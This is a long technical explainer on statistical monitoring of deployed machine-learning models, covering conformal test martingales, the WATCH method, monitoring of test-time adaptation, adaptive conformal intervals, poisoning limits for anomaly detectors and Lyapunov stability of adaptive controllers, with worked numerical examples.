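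Liu, Prinster and Orabona proved that if a detector limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, its delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the change, even if the distributions of the data before and after the change are known exactly. An engineer can avoid this growing delay by accepting a weaker guarantee, which limits only how often false alarms occur on average. A false alarm is then certain to happen eventually, which may be acceptable for a monitor that calls a technician but not for one that switches off a flight controller.

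### Alarms at harmless changes

Neither guarantee solves the second problem, because a martingale tests whether the data have changed, not whether the change is harmful. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified example in which a model uses only a patient's age to predict the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If the hospital starts to receive more young adults, the model's predictions become more accurate, because young adults are common in the training data and their risk is lower and less variable.

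The smaller errors produce larger p-values. A bettor with ε = 1 gains from these, as the other bettor gained from small ones. Thirteen p-values of 0.95 raise its wealth above 100, so the monitor signals a need for retraining even though the model has improved.

A martingale can also miss harmful changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tested 50 runs in which the mix of classes changed. When the change came at the beginning, the martingales didn't grow, because they compared shifted data only with other shifted data. When it came a little later, the martingales detected the shift in only a small fraction of the runs, even though it cut the classifier's accuracy by more than 10 percent. Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed tracking the model's losses directly and raising an alarm when they become too high.

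### How WATCH separates three kinds of change

Before raising an alarm, WATCH tries to correct for the change in the inputs. If the correction explains the new scores, the change is a covariate shift that the system can adapt to. If it doesn't, either the covariate shift is too extreme to correct or the relation between inputs and answers has changed (a concept shift).

The correction weights each calibration example in proportion to its *density ratio*, which is how many times as common such an input is now as it was in the calibration data. The weighted p-value is the total weight of the calibration examples that score higher than the new example, plus u times the new example's weight. All the weights, including the new example's, add up to 1.

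For example, suppose half of 100 calibration patients are under 40, but now four in five new patients are. The density ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the younger group and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the older group. Suppose the model's error exceeds 4 points for 10 of the 50 younger calibration patients and 40 of the 50 older ones. Without weights, a new patient with an error of 4 gets a p-value of about 0.50. With weights, the p-value is (10 × 1.6 + 40 × 0.4)/100 = 0.32, ignoring the new patient's own small weight. This matches the share of present patients whose errors exceed 4, so the weighted p-values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the bettor stops gaining.

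WATCH estimates the density ratio by training a second model to distinguish calibration inputs from recent ones. If this model was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input an 80 percent chance of being recent, the estimated ratio for that input is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

The full procedure runs two martingales side by side:

1. The main martingale starts with equal weights and scores the model's errors, like a standard martingale.
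2. The input martingale looks only at the inputs. Its score is the distance to the nearest neighbour among earlier inputs, so it can't react to a change in the correct answers alone.
3. When the input martingale crosses a first threshold, WATCH stops adding new examples to the calibration set and starts to weight the ones it has. It updates the estimated density ratio with every new observation.
4. If the main martingale still reaches the alarm threshold, WATCH signals that the model needs retraining.

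The correction helps only if the input martingale reacts first. If the main martingale reaches its threshold before the weighting starts to work, even a mild shift causes an alarm.

The correction breaks down when new inputs have almost no counterparts in the calibration data. If a hospital that has mostly treated young adults begins to receive 90-year-olds, the density ratio at that age is enormous, and most of the weight falls on the new patient because there are no older patients for comparison. WATCH surrounds each prediction with an interval meant to contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. Once the new patient's weight reaches 10 percent, a 90 percent interval has to include every possible answer, so it is always correct but gives the doctor no information.

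WATCH sets u to 0 whenever these empty intervals occur, so that they aren't mistaken for successful adaptation. With u at 0, a new patient whose own weight is 0.6 has a p-value of at most 0.4, and a bet on small p-values gains at least 10 percent. Repeating this bet would bring a bettor's wealth to 100 after at most 49 such patients.

The two martingales together give a diagnosis. The examples in the table are those of Prinster and colleagues, who simulated all three changes.

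| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis | Sepsis example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Mild covariate shift | More young adults |
| High | High | Extreme covariate shift | Patients much older than those in the training data |
| Low | High | Concept shift | A new strain that is especially severe in children |

The diagnosis can be wrong if two changes happen together. If a new strain arrives just as the hospital begins to treat more young adults, both martingales rise and WATCH reports an extreme covariate shift. An engineer might then collect data on rare ages instead of the new strain. Conversely, if the input martingale misses an extreme covariate shift, WATCH reports a concept shift.

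Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, had already split a martingale to find the cause of a change. He used one martingale for concept shift and another for changes in how often each class occurs, and showed that their product tests exchangeability as a whole. According to Prinster and colleagues, earlier tests for concept shift worked only for classification with a limited number of classes, while WATCH can also monitor models that predict a number.

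### Tests on real data

Prinster and colleagues first tested whether WATCH avoids raising alarms during harmless shifts. They trained small neural networks on three public data sets covering medical spending, bike rentals and superconducting materials. In the medical data, they sampled more young and highly educated patients after 500 normal observations. The standard method's 90 percent intervals then contained the true value more than 90 percent of the time, yet the standard martingale raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed its intervals, which still contained the true value about 90 percent of the time, and raised no alarm. These results are averages over 200 runs, and the other two data sets gave similar results.

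Next, they created concept shifts by changing the correct answers according to the inputs, and counted how many observations each method needed to raise an alarm. They set every method to a 1 percent lifetime false-alarm rate. The last column shows results for the loss-tracking method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, applied to the same weighted intervals.

| Data set | WATCH | Standard martingale | Loss tracking |
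|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast as loss tracking but no faster than the standard martingale, so its advantage over the standard martingale is that it raises fewer needless alarms. It was faster than loss tracking partly because the two methods have different aims. Loss tracking raises an alarm only if answers fall outside their intervals too often, while a martingale responds to any change in the ranking of the errors, even if most answers stay inside their intervals.

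The gap also shrinks under the weaker guarantee of an average of at least 20,000 observations between false alarms. WATCH then needed 102, 156 and 143 observations on the three data sets, and the corresponding version of loss tracking needed 111, 154 and 193. WATCH was still much faster to run, taking less than a second per run on the medical data, compared with 82 seconds for loss tracking.

Prinster and colleagues ran an image test that mixed clean photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, with brightened ones. At the lowest level of corruption, with more than half the images clean, the standard martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. At level 3, with 40 percent clean, the wealth in WATCH rose but stayed below the threshold. At level 5, with 30 percent clean, WATCH raised an alarm.

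In a larger test covering many types of corruption, Prinster and colleagues classed a mild mixture of clean and corrupted images as harmless. WATCH raised about a third as many needless alarms as the standard martingale, averaging 12.2 compared with 34.3 on CIFAR-10 and 7.3 compared with 25.4 on corrupted handwritten digits. However, WATCH missed slightly more shifts on the digits and at the lowest level of CIFAR-10 corruption, but fewer at the higher levels.

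The line between harmless and harmful changes is partly a matter of choice, as level 3 shows. Prinster and colleagues present the lack of an alarm at this level as successful adaptation in the brightness experiment, but they class level 3 as harmful in the larger test and would count the same result there as a missed alarm.

In tests of the diagnosis on the medical data, with one example of each kind of shift, the two martingales followed the expected patterns. The curves are averages over 200 runs, though, so they don't show how often a single run would lead to the wrong diagnosis. All the shifts were artificial, so the tests also don't show how well WATCH separates the mixed and gradual changes that occur in practice.

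### What the false-alarm bound assumes

The bound of 1/c depends on several assumptions, and online control systems violate some of them. The basic theory requires the order of the data to carry no information, but an aircraft's angle of attack at one moment nearly determines its value a twentieth of a second later. A bettor could profit from this pattern during normal flight, so the monitor would raise false alarms. Using only widely spaced readings would weaken the pattern but delay detection.

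WATCH allows the data to change over time, but only in certain ways. In the first four versions of the paper, Prinster and colleagues claimed that the weighted p-values are independent for any distribution as long as the weights are correct. They corrected this in the fifth version and added an assumption, *bag sufficiency*, under which each new observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. They found the gap while using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory.

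The counterexample has three observations, each either 0 or 1. The first two are coin flips. If they are equal, the third is another coin flip; otherwise it equals the second. Each weighted p-value is uniformly distributed on its own, but when the second p-value is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. Betting on a small third p-value only in these cases has an expected gain of 8.3 percent per bet even though nothing has gone wrong, so the bets are no longer fair and the bound fails.

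The correction doesn't affect the experiments, because WATCH tests for a covariate shift with independent observations, which satisfy bag sufficiency automatically. A controller's observations usually don't satisfy it. For example, an aircraft's next state depends mainly on its latest state, and the controller's commands help determine what the sensors record next.

A standard martingale adds each new observation to the calibration set, so shifted observations can make later ones look normal, as *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) describes. Suppose a failure makes every new error larger than all 100 calibration errors. The first new error gets a p-value below 0.01, but after 100 such errors have joined the set, the next one gets a p-value of about 0.25 on average.

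Keeping the calibration set fixed prevents this but introduces a bias. If the set contains unusually small errors, normal observations keep producing slightly low p-values, and a betting strategy that adapts to them can gain indefinitely. The test that Liu, Prinster and Orabona improved reduces the return on every bet by enough to cancel any gain from the set's limited size. *Predictive Rank Martingales* instead calculates the exact distribution of the next rank from the earlier ones, so its bets are fair without this reduction.

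WATCH fixes its calibration set when it starts to adapt and has no such penalty. The original theorem then applies directly only to the first observation after that point. For later observations, Prinster and colleagues assume that the calibration set is large enough to match the true distribution of scores. A user could instead draw a new calibration set for each observation, but this would require a lot of labelled data.

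The main martingale also needs the correct answer for every observation. A driving app gets it at the end of the trip, but a hospital may wait days to learn whether a patient had sepsis. Until then only the input martingale can run, and it can't distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one. (Some monitors work without labels, but they need other assumptions.)

### When the density ratio is wrong

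The weighted test checks both that the relation between inputs and answers is unchanged and that the estimated density ratio is correct. An alarm indicates that at least one of these is false, but not which one. Prinster and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data in which no straight line could separate old inputs from new ones. Logistic regression, which can draw only straight boundaries, estimated the ratio badly, and WATCH raised an alarm. A small neural network estimated it well, and WATCH adapted to the same shift without raising an alarm. The monitored model was no less safe with logistic regression, since its intervals contained the correct answer more often than required.

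Weighting the calibration examples cannot correct for some shifts, whichever estimator is used. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states that every new input must be possible under the calibration distribution, since otherwise there are no comparable examples to weight. Weighting also becomes harder as the number of measured quantities grows, because a classifier can then often tell old inputs from new ones almost perfectly, and nearly all the weight falls on a few examples. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports this collapse of the density ratio for embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text.

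Engineers can test a correction before they rely on it. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) presents a sequential test of whether proposed weights make the old inputs resemble the new ones closely enough. The weights must come from elsewhere, such as older data or a simulator, and stay fixed during the test. WATCH, by contrast, updates its weights from the data stream it monitors.

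A small set of recent labelled examples allows a more direct check. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares the scores of these examples with the weighted calibration scores. A clear difference shows that the weights are wrong or the relation has changed, but agreement rules out neither problem, because some concept shifts leave the scores unchanged. If a model used to overestimate every braking distance by five metres and now underestimates every one by five metres, the absolute error is the same, so the check misses a change that could cause a crash. WATCH also misses such changes when it uses the absolute error as its score.

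### Adaptation and physical danger

WATCH adapts to a shift by reweighting the calibration examples, which changes the width of the prediction intervals. It leaves the network's own weights unchanged, and an alarm signals that someone should retrain the network. Prinster and colleagues call a shift benign if the intervals still contain the correct answer at the target rate, and harmful if they don't. A shift therefore also counts as harmful if the intervals contain the correct answer too often, because they are then wider than necessary.

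This verdict is statistical and doesn't measure what happens to the machine. Suppose a car's network predicts braking distance from speed and road conditions, and its training data include plenty of wet roads. When it starts to rain, the inputs shift but the predictions remain accurate, so WATCH adapts without raising an alarm. If the car in front is 40 metres away and the network correctly predicts that the car needs 60 metres to stop, the shift is benign by this definition even though the car is about to crash.

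Classifying a change also takes time, during which the machine keeps moving. Prinster and colleagues describe moderate shifts that count as harmful at first and become benign once WATCH has collected enough data to estimate the density ratio. Until then, the intervals are unreliable. In their concept-shift tests, WATCH needed an average of between 116 and 190 observations to raise an alarm. At the F-15 simulator's 20 frames a second, that would take 6 to 10 seconds, whereas the flight network adapted to the stuck stabilator in 2.5 seconds. A damaged aircraft could leave its safe set before the martingale gave a result, even if the network could have learned to handle the failure.

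## Keeping a detector valid while the model and the data change

A detector's description of normal conditions can go out of date. Suppose a factory monitors a pump's vibration, which averages 2.0 millimetres per second, and raises an alarm when a reading is more than 0.5 away from that average. The factory then starts to pump a thicker liquid, and the healthy pump's vibration slowly climbs to 2.6. With a fixed boundary, the detector now raises false alarms all day. A detector that keeps recomputing the average from recent readings would adjust to the change and avoid these false alarms.

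But a wearing bearing might also raise the vibration from 2.0 to 2.6 at the same speed. The adaptive detector would follow that change too and classify the fault as normal. If the two series of readings are identical, no rule that uses only the readings can accept one and reject the other. The detector needs information from outside the data stream, such as correct answers, data that someone has checked, or a limit on how far the description may move.

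The problem is worse when the monitored network also learns, because its changing weights alter the scores even if the data stay the same.

### Learning without labels

*Test-time adaptation* is online learning from inputs alone, without the correct answers. A widely used method, TENT, makes a classifier's predictions more confident by adjusting its normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network. The adjustments reduce the entropy −Σ p ln p, where p runs over the probabilities the network gives to the classes. With two classes, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 when the probabilities change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1.

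Reducing the entropy of a network's predictions helps as long as the class it already favours is usually right. But entropy measures confidence, not correctness, and a network can reduce it to zero by assigning every input to the same class with a probability of 1. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) describe in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* how errors build up during long adaptation until the network predicts only a few classes for all inputs, a failure known as *model collapse*.

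One remedy is to restore the original weights at regular intervals. Lim and colleagues object that these resets happen regardless of how close the network is to collapse and erase useful knowledge along with the errors. Their method determines during use when to reset and which parts of the network to reset, then attempts to recover important knowledge lost in the reset.

### Estimating the error rate without labels

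Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, built a monitor for networks that adapt in this way. It raises an alarm when the average error rate since the start of use exceeds the original network's error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Since there are no labels during use, the monitor relies on the network's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the highest class probability. It works as follows:

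1. Before use, it measures the original network's error rate on 1,000 labelled examples and computes an upper limit for the true rate.
2. After each update, it runs the adapted network on the same 1,000 examples and chooses the uncertainty threshold that best separates wrong answers from right ones.
3. It flags every new input whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold.
4. It converts the share of flagged inputs into a lower limit for the error rate in use, and raises an alarm if this lower limit exceeds the upper limit from step 1 plus the tolerance.

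The monitor has to repeat step 2 because TENT lowers the network's uncertainty over time.

Step 4 starts from an identity:

error rate = flagged − (flagged but right) + (unflagged but wrong),

where each term is a share of all inputs. Without labels, the monitor can observe only the share of flagged inputs. Schirmer and colleagues therefore assume that, on average over the time in use,

(flagged but right, in use) ≤ (flagged but right, on the original examples) + (unflagged but wrong, in use).

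The error rate in use is therefore at least the share of inputs the monitor flags minus the share of original examples it flagged even though the network's answer was right. Suppose the original network got 20 percent of the labelled examples wrong, and the monitor flagged another 6 percent that the network got right. If the monitor now flags 40 percent of new inputs, at least 34 percent of the answers are wrong. That exceeds the original error rate by more than a tolerance of 5 percentage points, so the monitor raises an alarm once it has enough data to be confident in the figure.

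The assumption can fail if the network becomes unsure of correct answers. Suppose 40 percent of inputs are flagged, but the network answers half of those (20 percent of all inputs) correctly, and another 5 percent of inputs are unflagged but wrong. The assumption fails because 20 is more than 6 + 5. The true error rate is 40 − 20 + 5 = 25 percent, which is still tolerable, but the monitor computes 34 percent and may raise a false alarm.

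Confident errors can instead prevent an alarm. If the model is wrong on 50 percent of inputs and the monitor flags 10 percent, all of them errors, it misses the other 40 percent. The assumption still holds easily, but the computed lower limit on the error rate is only 4 percent, so there is no alarm. The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor detects a failure.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with four adaptation methods, a tolerance of 5 points and a 20 percent limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. On ImageNet photographs with the heaviest level of added noise, it raised an alarm with every method in fewer than 25 steps of 32 images each, or fewer than 800 images. It also detected the rise in errors when a network trained on American school portraits from 1930 to 1969 classified portraits from 1970 to 2013. It raised no alarm on clean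 photographs, or on satellite images from later years, where the error rate rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance.

When the noise increased gradually, the lower limit closely followed the one computed from true labels. A simpler monitor that treated the uncertainty itself as the error rate missed the failure in all but one case in this test. Schirmer and colleagues also tried the energy score in place of uncertainty, and it gave looser limits. They attribute this to the score being designed to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong answers.

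They also caused a collapse on purpose by running TENT with a very high learning rate on slightly noisy images. After a few steps the network assigned every image to one class, and the monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards. The labelled examples probably explain how a monitor based on uncertainty could catch a network that was confidently wrong. A collapsed network is wrong on almost all of these examples, so the best threshold drops until the monitor flags nearly every input.

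However, the labelled examples come from the original conditions, so an engineer cannot use them to detect a network that still handles those conditions well and makes confident errors only on new inputs. For adaptation methods that change only a network's last layer, uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones too poorly, and the alarm failed under severe shifts. Schirmer and colleagues got better results by replacing uncertainty with an input's distance from the nearest class prototype. An engineer still needs some labels from the new conditions to check whether a substitute for labels is suitable.

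The monitor can also be slow to respond because it averages over the whole time in use. The noise test did not measure this delay, since its images were corrupted from the first step. If a network runs for 1,000 steps with an error rate of 20 percent and then jumps to 60 percent, the running average needs another 143 steps to exceed 25 percent, even if the monitor detects every error.

### When the monitor uses the learner's own errors

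If correct answers do arrive, a system can use each error both to train the model and to check whether something has gone wrong. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested this design on forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, traffic and weather. A frozen model predicted the next 96 values, a small online learner corrected the forecast, and a test martingale (the running bet described in the previous section) monitored the learner's errors. The monitor raised at least one alarm in each of the 135 runs, even though Han and colleagues had not corrupted the data.

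One cause of false alarms is the overlap between forecasts. A 96-step forecast issued now and another issued one step later cover 95 of the same values, so a single unusual value affects 96 errors in a row. This violates the martingale's assumption that the order of the errors carries no information. Han and colleagues isolated the effect in a simulation in which nothing changed and at most about 3 of 60 runs should have raised an alarm. Only 2 or 3 runs did when each forecast had fresh values, compared with 58 or 59 when the values overlapped.

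Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee for a scorer that already had the correct parameters. For a scorer that was still learning, it reduced the number of alarms, but the guarantee remained unproven. It also gives the monitor only one error for every 96 it would otherwise receive.

The learner can also cause false alarms by itself. In another simulation, the data did not change, but the learner was still estimating how noisy they were. As the estimate settled, the average score rose from 90 to 96, and the monitor flagged the rise as a shift in all 60 runs. With a fixed noise estimate, only 1 to 3 runs raised an alarm.

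Adaptation can also hide a real change. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting shift, the learner adapted within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal, while the frozen model's errors stayed high. A monitor that checks only the adapted model therefore has little time to detect the shift, but one that also runs the frozen model can still detect it long afterward.

The frozen model's errors show that conditions have changed, and the adapted model's errors show whether the learner has kept up. If only the frozen model's errors are high, the learner has adapted to a change, and someone can check whether the cause was a thicker liquid or a worn bearing. The frozen model's errors overlap too, so they need the same spacing before they go into a martingale. The frozen model may also forecast better. It outperformed the adapted model in 29 of 30 comparisons with feedback that would be available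 in practice.

### An error level that corrects itself

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a method that starts from ordinary conformal prediction intervals and widens or narrows them as the data change. An ordinary interval meant to contain the correct answer 90 percent of the time extends from the prediction by the 90th percentile of recent errors. If the data shift, that percentile may be too small.

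Gibbs and Candès therefore replace the fixed error level of 10 percent with a working level αₜ, and use the percentile 1 − αₜ. After each prediction, they update it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the correct answer fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit). With a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and widens the next interval, while a hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, which is the ratio that a 10 percent error rate requires.

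Suppose a closed bridge makes every trip much longer than the driving-time app predicts. Three misses in a row lower the level from 0.10 to 0.055, then 0.010, then −0.035. A negative level produces an infinite interval, so the next prediction is certain to be a hit. The app gives seven of these useless intervals before the level returns to zero. By then, the recent errors include those from the longer trips, so later intervals can be finite and still wide enough to contain the actual driving times.

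The infinite intervals are also what makes the guarantee work. Because the level can't fall any further once it is negative, or rise any further once it exceeds 1, it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates over T predictions gives

αT₊₁ − α₁ = γ(αT − number of misses), where αT₊₁ is the level after the last update.

The left side is bounded, so the number of misses can't stray far from αT. Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses differs from the target by at most

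(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

In the example, the bound is 19/T, so after 1,000 predictions the miss rate must be between 8.1 and 11.9 percent. The bound holds for any sequence of data, including one that an opponent chooses. With γ = 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès used in their tests, the bound is 181/T, so it takes 18,100 predictions to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target. A smaller step size keeps the intervals steadier but requires more predictions to reach the same bound.

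In a test on stock market volatility, the coverage of ordinary intervals repeatedly strayed from the 90 percent target, as with the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Over two-year windows, the coverage of the adaptive intervals stayed as close to the target as it would if hits and misses were independent and random. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks they show because the ordinary method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method performed well on all 12 they examined.

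The guarantee covers only the average over the stream, so it gives no probability for the next prediction. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual guarantee for this reason. Suppose a car's braking predictions keep improving on a long straight road and produce 80 hits in a row. The level rises from 0.10 to 0.50, so the next interval is only as wide as the median recent error. If the car then reaches ice, it can have 12 misses in a row before the interval becomes infinite. The miss rate over the 92 predictions is then 13 percent, which is well within the bound even though all the misses happen on the ice.

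Using this rule to set the threshold of an anomaly detector would also be a mistake. If every miss raises an alarm, the rule keeps the long-run alarm rate at 10 percent regardless of the machine's condition. After a permanent fault, the threshold loosens until nine readings in ten pass again.

### A safety monitor that learns

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) avoids this mistake by adapting the allowance for prediction errors and keeping the safety limit fixed. Its monitor predicts a vehicle's next five positions from its last five and computes a safety margin, which is the smallest distance to any obstacle minus a required clearance. A negative margin counts as a violation. The monitor uses the rule of Gibbs and Candès to estimate how much it may be overestimating this margin. That estimate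 is the allowance, and the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted margin is smaller than it.

For example, suppose a model car must stay at least 0.30 metres from the walls and the monitor predicts a minimum distance of 0.50 metres, leaving a margin of 0.20 metres. An allowance of 0.10 metres fits within that margin, so there is no alarm. If recent predicted distances have been too large and the allowance has grown to 0.25 metres, the same prediction triggers an alarm.

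Large allowances cause false alarms, so Lin and colleagues also improve the predictor. The monitor saves the stretches of driving that it predicted badly, groups similar ones and trains an additional predictor on each group. During use, it picks the predictor whose training data best match the recent motion. It has to keep the old predictors because retraining improved predictions at corners but worsened them on straight sections that the original predictor had handled well.

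Lin and colleagues tested the monitor in two simulations. In one, a small car drove around a square hallway using 21 distance measurements from a laser scanner, some of which were missing or noisy. In the other, a race car trained with one other vehicle on the track and was then tested with up to five. The table gives recall, the share of violations that the monitor predicted, followed by precision, the share of alarms that were correct.

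| Test | Ordinary intervals | Adaptive intervals | Adaptive intervals and learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, five measurements missing | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.76 |
| Hallway, heavy noise | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.79 |
| Race track, up to five other vehicles | 0.90 / 0.67 | 0.97 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

When measurements were missing, adaptive intervals didn't improve recall, but retraining did. Retraining also increased the average warning from 3.1 to 4.75 time steps, out of a possible five. In the other two tests, adaptive intervals caught more violations but also raised more false alarms, some of which retraining removed. On the race track, about four in ten alarms were still false.

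Ordinary intervals were meant to contain the true margin 90 percent of the time, but did so only 72 percent of the time under heavy noise and 64 percent with five other vehicles. Adaptive intervals stayed within their theoretical limits, but those limits are loose over a short drive. With γ = 0.005, the proof guarantees only 79.5 percent coverage over 200 steps, the longest hallway run. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage, and the share of safe runs dropped suddenly when the car reached sharp corners.

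The monitor received the exact positions of the vehicle and all obstacles, so the missing laser measurements affected only the controller. On a real car, the same fault might affect the monitor too. The controller was a frozen network, so only the monitor learned. Lin and colleagues write that the method can also be applied to controllers that learn online, but they leave that test to future work.

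### How far bad data can move a boundary

A learning detector trains only on data it accepts, which limits how fast a fault or an attacker can shift its boundary. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated this limit for a detector that accepts any point within radius r of the average of its training data.

The detector accepts a point only if it lies within a radius r of the centre. If the detector always averages over n points, each accepted point can move the centre by at most r/n, and i accepted points can move it by at most ir/n. With a window of 1,000 points, each point can move the centre by at most a thousandth of the radius, but 1,000 points can move it by a full radius.

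If the detector never discards a point, the average covers more and more points, so each new one moves the average less. The steps shrink from 1/n to 1/(n + 1), 1/(n + 2) and so on, and add up to at most about ln(1 + i/n) radii. Both detectors in the table start with 1,000 points.

| Movement of the centre | Accepted points needed, window of 1,000 | Accepted points needed, growing average |
|---|---|---|
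| 1 radius | 1,000 | about 1,720 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | about 6,390 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | about 147,400 |

The growing average is much harder to corrupt, but for the same reason it hardly adapts to legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov also tested a window in which each new point replaces the old point most similar to it. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of bad points, although this rule might be expected to preserve the variety of the data.

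Suppose the pump sends one reading a minute and the detector gives each new reading a weight of 1/1,000. The centre then lags behind a steady drift by about as much as the vibration changes in 1,000 minutes, or 17 hours. If wear raises the bearing's vibration from 2 to 8 millimetres per second over 30 days, the lag is only about 0.14, far below the 0.5 that triggers an alarm, so the detector raises no alarm even though the vibration quadruples. A growing average that starts with 1,000 readings would raise an alarm on the fifth day, at about 2.9 millimetres per second, but it would also raise one if a thicker liquid caused the same increase.

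The limit is much tighter if most of the data are good. Kloft and Laskov prove that if a share ν of the incoming points is bad, the expected movement of the centre never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the contamination lasts, because the good points keep pulling the centre back. The limit is 0.053 radii when 5 percent of the points are bad and 0.11 radii when 10 percent are.

They checked this result on recorded web traffic with 20 kinds of known attack. Depending on the kind, between about 5 and 15 percent of the traffic had to be bad before the detector would accept the attack as normal. For one attack, the formula gave a threshold of 15.2 percent, and in a simulation the detector rejected the attack at 14 percent and accepted it at 16 percent.

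This protection depends on the good data staying centred where they began, which is plausible for a busy website where an attacker controls a small part of the traffic. It does not work against wear, because a worn bearing affects every reading and leaves no good ones to pull the centre back.

### Delayed updates, reference data and human labels

Kloft and Laskov recommend holding back new data for a period, such as 24 hours, before the detector learns from them. During the delay, the operator can estimate how often the updated detector would reject data known to be normal. If this false-alarm rate exceeds a limit, the operator switches learning off and restores an earlier, safe version of the detector. In their tests, a limit of 0.5 percent was high enough to avoid needless interruptions. Such a delay suits a web server better than a damaged aircraft, which may have only seconds to adapt.

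The check depends on reference data that the detector can't change. For the pump, these could be readings from the first week after an inspection. Once the boundary has shifted far enough with the bearing's wear, the detector rejects these old readings, which reveals the drift. It would also reject them after a change of liquid, so someone still has to find the cause.

Human labels can provide the missing information, but they are expensive. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed by combining a few human labels with many labels from another model. Suppose the second model labels 10,000 images, and the monitored network disagrees with 12 percent of these labels. People then label another 100 images. The network is wrong on 20 of them but disagrees with the second model on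 only 13. The second model's labels understate the error rate by about 7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 7 = 19 percent.

The 100 human labels alone would give a standard error of 4 points. If the two counts differ because of only seven images, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the monitor can detect a rise in errors sooner. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms that holds however bad the second model is, since the human labels correct its average error. They therefore don't need the assumption that Schirmer and colleagues made. But the people must label a random sample of current inputs, because a sample of easy cases would make the correction wrong.

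Operators can also use fresh labels to decide whether to deploy an adapted system. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In each round of adaptation, the robot attempts a set of new calibration tasks under current conditions, and the method accepts a setting only if the number of failures is low enough. To keep the total probability of accepting a bad setting below δ, it tests each of K candidate settings at the stricter level δ/K.

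Such a check takes time. With ten candidate settings, a 5 percent chance of error and a maximum failure rate of 10 percent, the robot would have to complete 51 tasks without failure for a setting to pass, since 0.9⁵¹ is the first power of 0.9 below 0.005 (5 percent divided by ten). The result covers only that round and the conditions during those tasks. If the conditions change the next day, the robot needs a new set of calibration tasks.

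## Checking that the learning process itself is stable

A detector can check a network's inputs, outputs and errors without checking the rule that changes its weights. That rule can destabilise a machine even when the data are good. On the F-15, full-stick rolls tended to push the weights towards values that made the system overreact to every error. Tiwari's *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* cites the 1967 crash of an X-15 research aircraft as a case of adaptive control leading to instability.

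Control engineers can sometimes prove that a learning rule is stable by finding a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is never negative and falls as the system settles, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction.

### The basic proof

Take a machine with a single state x, such as its speed, that changes at the rate

ẋ = f(x) + u,

where u is the controller's command and f is unknown. Assume for now that f is a weighted sum of known features, f(x) = w*·φ(x), and that only the correct weights w* are unknown. The controller has its own weights w and should make x follow a target x_d. The *tracking error* is e = x − x_d, and the *weight error* is w̃ = w* − w.

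The controller issues the command

u = ẋ_d − ke − w·φ(x).

The first term follows the target, the second counteracts the error with strength k, and the third cancels the estimated f. Substituting this command into the first equation gives ė = −ke + w̃·φ, so the tracking error would decay to zero if the weights were correct.

The learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the tracking error times that weight's feature, ẇ = γeφ, where γ is the learning speed. As a Lyapunov function, take

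V = ½e² + |w̃|²/(2γ).

Its rate of change is

V̇ = e(−ke + w̃·φ) − e(w̃·φ) = −ke².

The learning rule was chosen so that the two terms with w̃ cancel. V therefore never rises, which limits both errors for all time. |e| can never exceed √(2V₀), where V₀ is the starting value of V. As long as the features stay bounded, the tracking error also shrinks to zero.

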